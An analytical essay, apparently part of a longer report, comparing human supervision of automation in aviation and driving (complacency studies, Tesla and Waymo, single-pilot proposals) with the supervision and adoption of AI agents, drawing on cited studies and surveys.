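*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system faults, and they had to notice when it missed one. The share of faults the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

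After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation performed at a constant level were substantially worse at noticing its failures. This included some whose automation performed poorly throughout, so the problem may have been consistency rather than high reliability. People may have had little reason to keep checking a machine whose performance never changed.

When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very well, whether or not the reliability varied. This seems to conflict with the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, but a 30-minute session was barely long enough to reach the limit she gave. The result also suggests that the complacent participants were still paying attention, but to the steering and the fuel. Dividing attention this way is reasonable if the automation rarely fails, and people do the same when they start an agent and answer email while it works.

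Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Habituation explains this decline better than complacency does, because the testers approved each command themselves and had no automated check to rely on.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also describes how automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information, leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't flag and to follow the aid when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. If the same is true of AI agents, telling users to review the results carefully will achieve little by itself.

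The 1993 experiment suggests that varying the reliability of automation could be a remedy, but few customers would buy such a system. Bainbridge had already advised against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use and graded their flying. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

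The study therefore supported Bainbridge's prediction about knowledge more than her prediction about manual control. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Active supervision may preserve some of these skills, but a study of 16 pilots can't rule out that the less attentive ones were already weaker at the tasks.

A crew can also lose track of its position while the instruments are working. In September 1983, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul drifted far off course into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the crew had programmed the route incorrectly and then failed to notice where they were. An aircraft flies just as smoothly on the wrong course, so the crew may have had little reason to check. This looks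 more like a failure of monitoring than a loss of skill.

### A month with a Volvo

Drivers have had a similar supervisory job since carmakers began selling partial automation, which steers within a lane and keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with such a system, called Pilot Assist, and filmed them. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle their phones.

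IIHS later found errors in how the team had coded the video and corrected *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). According to the correction, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month (originally 2) and 17 times as likely to drive hands-free (originally 12).

Even the corrected ratios are based on very little driving. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed these ten drivers again, along with 19 others, in *Rinse and repeat*. The original ten had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. But the usable video included only 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist driving in the first period and 1.0 hour in the second, so their combined hands-free time rose from about half a minute to about four minutes.

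In the second period, the odds of hands-free driving were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 to 88, so the increase is believable but its size is very uncertain.

The table compares the first two weeks with the last two for all three groups. "Distracted" covers handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming and similar activities.

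| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, whole month | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |
| Time distracted, driving manually | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Time distracted, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Time with both hands off, with Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

The results for Groups A and B fit the idea that attention weakens with exposure. At first, drivers in both groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but by the second half of the month they were more distracted. Group B drivers hardly ever let go of the wheel, but they spent 24% of their later Pilot Assist time on activities such as eating and grooming.

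Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, and this barely changed. Its nine drivers did more than four-fifths of the study's Pilot Assist driving, so most of the data show high but steady distraction. They drove after Volvo had updated the software twice, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. The researchers had also recruited them for their highway mileage. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent highway driving may lead people to relax sooner, because partial automation works well on highways.

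The growth in groups A and B may also partly reflect who kept using the system. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that some cautious drivers tried Pilot Assist and then gave it up, which left more trusting drivers with a larger share of the later hours. Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users has a similar weakness.

### How drivers learned the reminders

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people responded to Tesla's reminders. They lent 14 people who had never used partial automation a Model 3 and recorded them for a month, during which the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

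Autopilot monitored attention by checking whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a blue light on the central screen and displayed a message telling the driver to apply some. If the driver didn't respond, it added short tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car down and turned off automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

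The drivers received 3,858 reminders, and all but 72 ended at the silent first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated past that stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers were letting the first reminder appear more often but responding before it escalated.

In video from the seconds around each first-stage reminder, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and the screen, and on activities unrelated to driving, each rose by 9 points. Drivers still took nearly three seconds to put a hand on the wheel, but they let go about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. They answered about 3% of the reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

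The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, but 56% of the time during it. In about half the cases, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register.

Sixteen reminders ended with Autopilot locking the driver out, and 12 of these lockouts involved the same driver. Only one lockout happened in the fourth week, so the penalty may have worked. Mueller and colleagues conclude that well-designed reminders can make driving safer because people learn from them.

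But drivers learned how to satisfy the sensor. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), David Harkey, the institute's president, said that if you train people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. Users could presumably learn to satisfy an agent's watch mode in the same way.

The study coded behaviour only around the reminders, so it can't show how much attention drivers paid over a whole trip. Fewer long lapses might make driving safer even if short ones became more common.

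### Fatal crashes

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. He may have touched the wheel for longer, since the sensor could miss a resting hand.

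Ford's BlueCruise lets people drive hands-free on some roads and uses a camera to check where they are looking. The safety board has investigated two fatal crashes involving it. According to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, the driver in the Texas crash was looking for navigation information on the car's screen, and the driver in the Pennsylvania crash was impaired and using a phone. Watching a driver's eyes checks attention more directly than measuring force on the wheel, but it did not prevent these crashes.

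Crash investigators see only the drives that ended badly, so they can't tell how often inattentive drivers get home safely or how often attentive ones correct the car in time. Experiments fill part of this gap. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers occupied with another task did not recover when the automation unexpectedly failed, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for a failure.

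Better software may not solve the problem. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, August 2026) reports on a 1,000-mile evaluation by AMCI Testing. The evaluators found that Tesla's system controlled the car much better than before, but its smoothness led drivers to lower their guard and miss sudden errors. Bainbridge would have expected this, though an evaluator's impressions are weaker evidence than filmed behaviour.

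### Evidence that supervision can work

Automation can be safe overall even when the people supervising it are inattentive. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since the 1970s, while airlines automated more of the flying. Better engines, training and warning systems also contributed, but automation very probably prevented more accidents than complacent pilots caused. Bainbridge herself cited a study in which people controlled a simulated aircraft better with an autopilot when they had a lot to do, but better by hand when they had only one simple thing to control.

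Partial automation in cars has no comparable record. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance data that it prevents collisions, and Harkey compared it to power windows and heated seats. The data would also show little benefit if the automation prevented some crashes but driver inattention caused about as many others.

Some drivers also seem to relax selectively. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American research charity, monitored drivers on their regular commutes for six to eight weeks. Carey reports in *Trust but Verify* that their attention tended to drop, but that they also used the automation more when the road was less demanding. Reagan and colleagues describe a study by McDonnell and colleagues whose result conflicts with their own. After six weeks with a partially automated car, drivers in that study had a higher mental workload with the automation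 on than when driving manually, which suggests they were working to supervise it.

Two MIT studies of Tesla owners produced findings that seem to conflict but could both be right. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, described one that examined 18,928 instances of Autopilot being switched off and found that drivers stayed vigilant and took over in difficult situations. A later one, covered in Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds*, found that drivers looked at the road less before Autopilot disengaged than after they returned to manual driving. People may look away when the road is easy and still take over when it gets hard. A count of successful takeovers also leaves out the times when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

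Design can also affect attention. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering slightly without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and careful drivers may have preferred such cars already. But the design is sensible because it gives drivers a reason to stay involved, rather than just checking whether they are paying attention.

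*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people can adapt, and it objects to treating human variability mainly as a fault to eliminate. The Tesla drivers used this ability to get around the reminders, but other drivers use it to notice hazards the designers hadn't planned for.

The driving studies are also small and short. The Volvo and Tesla trials followed 43 drivers in total for about a month each, and Mueller and colleagues don't know whether their drivers' habits had settled by the end. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car. The simulator experiment in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) ran the automation for only several minutes at a time, too short to test the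 boredom and fatigue of watching it for hours.

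## Did supervised driving and flying lead to unsupervised operation?

Google's car project, Tesla and the airlines all had automation that usually worked well with a person watching. Google's project, now Waymo, gave up on asking customers to watch and built cars that need no driver. Tesla sold supervised automation for about ten years before it removed the driver from some of its cars. Airlines have used capable autopilots for much longer, but European and American rules still require two pilots on large passenger aircraft.

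### Google's test on its own employees

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project. These volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into one lane and turned on the self-driving feature. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew they would be on camera.

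The volunteers liked the system. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after her commute. But the volunteers did not watch the road as they had promised, and one man turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Customers who had signed no such promise and were not being filmed would probably have paid even less attention.

Google also cited studies of how long drivers take to regain control. In one, drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough for a car to travel more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed.

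Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) describes footage from 2013 of employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later told reporters that the company had planned a highway product as a quick way into the market, and dropped it a couple of days after the nap.

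Krafcik was not there at the time, and the 2015 post suggests a slower decision than his account does. The team first considered features that would keep drivers engaged, and it also wanted cars for people who can't drive. Driver inattention was probably the main reason for the decision, though not the only one. Neither account mentions pressure from a regulator or fear of lawsuits.

The decision delayed Google by years. Waymo did not open its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix until 2020, and in the meantime it paid trained test drivers to sit behind the wheel. Waymo used human supervision to develop its cars, but it never sold a product that depended on it.

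### Waymo's evidence

Software now does part of the supervising. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI system in the car that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. A second system, called the Critic, looks for bad driving in trips on the road and in simulations.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for average human drivers in the same areas:

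| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and Waymo had about 3.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, requires from every operator of driverless cars, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The human estimate excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. These limitations do not easily explain such a large gap. The gap is good evidence that these cars are safer than the average driver in these places, which Waymo needed to show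 to operate without a human driver.

### Tesla's changing attention rules

Tesla sold two supervised systems, Autopilot and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving (FSD), and relied on reminders to keep drivers attentive. Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD shouldn't have to see reminders to hold the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. Bishop (2023) reports in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, then began asking about the plan.

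The proposal treated experience as a reason for less checking. Experienced drivers may know better where the software fails, but the Volvo trials suggest that some become less attentive as they get used to automation.

Tesla's rules did not loosen steadily after that. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, which NHTSA had found inadequate. In 2024 it began monitoring FSD drivers mainly with a cabin camera, so those who kept their eyes on the road no longer had to tug at the wheel regularly. This made supervision less tedious but did not necessarily weaken it, since a camera checks attention more directly than tugs at the wheel do.

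American regulators mostly acted after something went wrong. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports nearly 50 special crash investigations since 2016 into Teslas with driver assistance, including one into a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in June 2026. In Europe, Tesla needed approval before it could offer FSD. Finland and Italy allowed it only in the last quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's annual meeting. By then 1.7 million people worldwide were paying for FSD, which still required them to supervise.

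### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla used the same line of software for a taxi service that opened in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026, Musk announced that the monitors were being removed. An independent tracking site first found signs in August that the whole Austin fleet ran without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026).

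Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), and more than a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By December the total was 10 million, and the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. Sina, citing Tesla's safety report, says that nobody was injured and no airbag deployed between 22 January and 18 October.

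Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin would have about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles, but only 0.17 involving a serious injury or death. Going a million miles without any injury is therefore mildly encouraging, but going that far without a serious one shows almost nothing, because most human drivers would do the same. Tesla's clean record also ends on 18 October, so it may leave out most of the 10 million miles.

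Tesla's critics read the federal crash reports less favourably. In the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that the taxis' crashes have grown faster than their mileage, and points to five interventions by remote operators. Both accounts could be accurate, since a car can have many minor crashes without injuring anyone.

People also still help the cars remotely. Musk said in December that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles from a distance (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Tesla planned to sell a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, to private customers that month, but it had not finished the software that would let an owner free a stuck one. Waymo also has remote staff who advise its cars, so for both companies "unsupervised" means that nobody in the car has to watch.

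### Can supervised miles prove unsupervised safety?

Tesla says cars using FSD have one-ninth as many major collisions as the American average. Motorhead disputes Tesla's method and counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments during supervised driving in the first nine months of 2026, far more than a year earlier, though people also drove more miles with the system. Even if Tesla's figure is right, it measures the software together with an alert or half-alert driver, who can brake to prevent crashes that the software would have had alone.

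Waymo similarly calls improving driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". It argues that human supervisors handle unusual situations without noticing, so the developers never learn what the car would have done. Waymo competes with Tesla, and Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* treats the remark as a rebuke. Tesla started with driver assistance and has now logged miles without a driver, which counts against the strongest version of Waymo's claim. But by June Waymo had driven about 27 times as far without a driver, so it has much better evidence on rare, serious crashes.

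Customers' familiarity with FSD doesn't seem to have led Tesla to pursue driverless cars. The company was already advertising cars with the hardware for full self-driving in 2016, when few people had used even Autopilot for long. Supervised driving did give Tesla revenue and road data while the software improved.

Supervised driving also left drivers with most, but not all, of the legal responsibility. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot's design had permitted the driver to rely on it too much in a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, and in August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for another fatal crash. It is much harder for a company to blame the customer when the car has no driver.

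### Why airliners still have two pilots

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. In the 1980s, automation took over most of the flight engineer's work, which reduced the cockpit crew of new large airliners from three to two.

The aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", according to the news site Travel Tomorrow. One pilot would fly during part of the cruise while the other rested outside the cockpit, and both would be present for take-off and landing.

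EASA required flights with one pilot at the controls to be at least as safe as flights with two, and commissioned a study to find out whether they could be. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and covers rest periods of up to 150 minutes. Existing rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

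Some results supported the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether one pilot had been resting or both had been on duty, although few pilots took part. Workload stayed comfortable during normal cruise. But pilots flying alone reported boredom, and crews found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. One pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

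Several problems had no clear solution:

- A pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to an earlier simulation. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- Someone who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found it hard to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery time.
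- No technology could check the flying pilot's decisions as broadly as a colleague does.
- Pilots need a toilet break about every two hours, and the one flying would have to stay belted in.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", not that the flights would be dangerous. They could not judge whether some of the systems manufacturers planned would solve the problems, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. Under EASA's rule, the lack of proof was enough to stop the proposal.

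EASA has since turned to the "Smart Cockpit", a set of tools that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. Manufacturers will first have to prove the benefits of these tools in ordinary two-pilot flights. Tesla also developed its software under supervision, but an American carmaker can release a new version to more than a million drivers without asking a regulator to compare it with the old one.

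### Manufacturers and unions

Airbus has said that pilots could achieve a better balance by organising their time in the cockpit differently. Rutten and colleagues say another aim is to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, but they do not expect savings unless regulators also change the limits on flying hours.

Christian Scherer, who ran Airbus's airliner business, called single-pilot flights "technologically feasible" but added, in remarks quoted in AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*, that "you might as well go to a zero-man cockpit". An aircraft with one pilot must cope if that pilot collapses, so it needs nearly everything an aircraft with no pilot would need. Claims Journal's *Pilot Groups Raise Alarm About the Push for One-Person Cockpits on Flights* (2023) describes the same hurdle in the regulations, which would require manufacturers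 to show that an accident caused by a disabled pilot was essentially impossible.

Pilots' unions, which have jobs to protect, oppose the change. EASA's study supports their main safety arguments, that pilots check each other's work and take over if one falls ill. The American union ALPA considers the proposal "paused and not over" (AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished*, 2025). In July 2025, 43 US senators also urged American regulators to oppose the idea (Mexico Business News' *US Senators Oppose FAA Plan for Single-Pilot Flights*, 2025). In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the unions' campaign and brought in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

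Regulators kept the second pilot despite decades of reliable autopilots because the companies that wanted smaller crews had to prove that safety would not suffer. In American driving, the burden of proof fell on the regulator, so a company could sell supervised automation until the regulator found a defect in it.

### How far the comparison fits AI agents

Waymo's original reason for giving up on supervision applies to only some AI agents. A car at 65 mph can't wait for its driver to respond, but an agent can wait all night at a permission prompt, and a team can take a day to review a pull request. A programmer who looks away for ten minutes usually loses nothing. The comparison with driving is closer when an agent is allowed to send an email or delete a database without asking.

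Whoever takes over also needs to know what has been going on, and extra time doesn't solve that part of the handover problem. The pilots in EASA's study found it hard to rejoin a flight after a rest, even with a colleague to brief them. Someone who returns to an agent after six hours often has to rely on a summary by the agent whose work they are supposed to check.

Safety is also harder to prove for agents. Waymo can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with police records. Agents have no common unit of work, most companies don't publish their agents' failures, and a wrong figure in a sales forecast can go unnoticed. To show with 95% confidence that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a company would need about 30,000 tasks without a serious mistake. The tasks would have to resemble what customers ask for later, and somebody would have to check each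 one well enough to notice a failure.

Waymo's cars also do one job on roads the company has mapped. An agent that only updates software libraries, in a sandbox and with good tests, is in a similar position. But when an agent has access to someone's email, files and bank, its automated reviewer has to work out what the user wanted, which is much less definite than a speed limit. Attackers may also be trying to mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

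Aviation and AI products differ in the people who use them as well as in the machines. Airline pilots hold licences, train repeatedly for failures and report incidents that other crews can learn from. Most users of AI agents have no training in supervising them, and few companies have to report an agent's mistakes.

The quality of supervision affects how much safety is lost when the supervisor is removed. A replacement for the second pilot has to match a trained colleague sitting a metre away. Claude Code's auto mode only had to beat testers who missed most of the dangerous commands, which is a much lower standard. Airlines got good supervisors by training them and giving them a colleague and clear procedures, whereas software companies have mostly relied on dialogue boxes that ask the user for approval.

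Responsibility is also divided differently. A passenger in a Waymo doesn't have to watch the road and isn't the driver if the car crashes, but Cowork's users remain responsible for what Copilot does while they are away.

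## Did assistants lead people to accept agents?

Using an assistant probably made people somewhat more willing to try an agent. There is much less evidence that it made them willing to leave an agent unsupervised. Better models, employers' decisions and new default settings can explain much of the growth in delegation.

The on-ramp hypothesis combines four claims:

1. Assistants gave people experience of useful AI.
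2. That experience made them more willing to delegate.
3. Companies then offered agents to the same people, in products they already used.
4. Without assistants, people would have accepted agents later, or fewer of them would have done so.

The hypothesis depends most on the last claim. The other three could all be true even if people would have accepted agents just as quickly without having used an assistant.

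### Microsoft's three phases

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) presents assistants as the first of three phases. In this phase, an assistant helps people do the same work faster. In the second, agents join teams as "digital colleagues" that take on specific tasks, such as writing a product launch plan. In the third, agents run whole business processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. Microsoft pointed out that AI for programmers had gone from code completion to chat to agents in three years, and predicted that office work would follow the same pattern. In a guide for customers, Microsoft labels the assistant phase "Foundation".

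This fairly describes the order in which Microsoft released its products, but the order doesn't show that one phase caused the next. A product that can do five minutes of work normally appears before one that can do five hours of it, whether or not the first changes anyone's attitude. Microsoft also sells products for all three phases. It acknowledges that the progression isn't strictly linear and that many organisations will be in all three phases at once.

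Its own survey suggests that some companies were automating work with agents before all their staff had AI. In it, 46% of business leaders said their companies were using agents to fully automate workflows or processes, but only 24% said their companies had deployed AI across the whole organisation. If the same leaders answered both questions, at least 22% worked at companies that had done the first but not the second, though some staff there may have had assistants.

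### Karpathy's adjustable autonomy

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who spent five years working on Tesla's Autopilot, proposed in a 2025 talk that users choose how much autonomy to give an AI product. He called this an "autonomy slider" in his slides, which the newsletter Latent Space annotated. According to Circleback's *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, his main example was the code editor Cursor, where one key completes the current line and other shortcuts let the AI change a block, a file or the whole project.

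A programmer who is happy with the completions can try the next level of delegation on a small job and go back if it fails. This is probably the most plausible way for assistants to lead people to accept agents, because each step risks little and teaches the user something about the AI.

Karpathy wanted to keep AI "on the leash", partly because nobody can quickly verify a change of 1,000 lines. He didn't argue that everyone should end up at the highest level of autonomy, and Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* describes his preference as "partial autonomy" rather than full automation.

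Programmers also don't seem to adjust their agents' autonomy much from task to task. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Many may pick a level they are comfortable with and use it for most of their work.

### Did experience make people more willing to delegate?

By 2025 many workers had found assistants useful, but they were still a minority. In Microsoft's survey, 45% of employees used generative AI for work at least several times a week, and 20% said it saved them an hour or more a day. Leaders used it more, and 78% of them trusted it to help with their most important tasks, compared with 66% of employees. That fits the hypothesis that using assistants made people more willing to accept agents. But leaders' experience of delegating to people could also explain the difference, and Microsoft suggests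 that managing agents suits their skills.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), which used company records on tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers to see who tried Copilot's command-line agent between January and April 2026. Compared with engineers who had not used Copilot in a code editor during the previous 13 weeks, those who had used it on up to 14 days had 49% higher odds of trying the agent in any given week, and those who had used it on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds.

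But among people who tried the agent, the earlier Copilot users were less likely to keep using it. Their odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days were 12% to 15% lower. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these users had a familiar tool to fall back on.

The higher rate of trying the agent outweighs the lower retention. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 engineers with no recent Copilot use tried the agent by the end of April, and 10 of those 20 kept using it. Heavy Copilot users had 83% higher weekly odds of trying it and 15% lower odds of staying, so about 33 of every 100 would have tried it and about 15 would have kept using it.

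None of this proves that using Copilot led engineers to use agents. Engineers who enjoy new tools would probably have tried both. Copilot in the editor also had an agent mode by then, so some of its users may already have been delegating.

Colleagues' use of the agent was a stronger predictor. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. Having a direct manager who used it was associated with 82% higher odds, about the same increase as for 60 days of Copilot use. People may copy their colleagues or follow their managers' hints, but the pattern could also arise because similar people tend to work together.

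People can try an agent without letting it work unchecked. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and used the answers to estimate the most autonomy each would accept for a task. Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy. An extra standard deviation of experience was associated with 29% higher odds of letting AI proceed without required approval. Only 26% of answers allowed this, so on a simple reading the extra experience would raise the share to about 31%.

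The difference is modest, and people who already liked the idea of autonomous AI may have sought out more experience with it. The type of task mattered more. The odds of accepting that much autonomy were 60% lower for design and planning than for writing and fixing code.

A similar association appears outside programming. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks, including booking travel and managing subscriptions. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. This held after accounting for their general attitude to AI and how often they used chatbots, so general enthusiasm is a less likely explanation. But people may start using AI on the tasks they most want to get rid of, which would produce the same result.

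An experiment supports part of the mechanism. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought an AI was more likely to be right were more likely to hand decisions over to it. As they saw how well it did, they adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. For example, if the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 80%, a typical participant would have raised it to about 70%. Experience can therefore increase delegation, but perhaps quite slowly.

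### Agents in familiar products

Companies added agents to assistants that people already used, such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. This may have worked because people knew the products rather than because they had learned to trust AI.

*Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) examined 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, which had added an AI shopping assistant. The best predictor of who used the assistant was how heavily they already used Ctrip. Older customers adopted it more than younger ones, the opposite of the usual pattern for general-purpose AI. The study is about an assistant, but if the same is true of agents, a popular product could introduce agents to people with little AI experience.

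Some agents also reached people who had never needed a coding assistant. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists three app builders, v0, Bolt.new and Lovable, released between October 2023 and November 2024. These tools turn a written description into a working web application and are aimed at people who don't program. By July 2026, Codex had also gained many users outside software development.

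Most of these people had probably used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, so they skipped coding assistants rather than assistants altogether. The companies don't seem to have published how many of their agents' users had never used a chatbot.

### Models became able to finish longer tasks

Agents may have spread when they did simply because they had started to work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

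METR (2026) found a slower doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a horizon of an hour in March 2025 implies one of roughly six minutes in March 2023, when Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot. An agent that failed at half of six-minute tasks would have been little use for unattended work, however willing people were to delegate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, although the doubling time hardly changed. Even so, a six-minute horizon would become at most about 14 minutes.

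METR's results also help explain why programming came first. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Delegation saves labour

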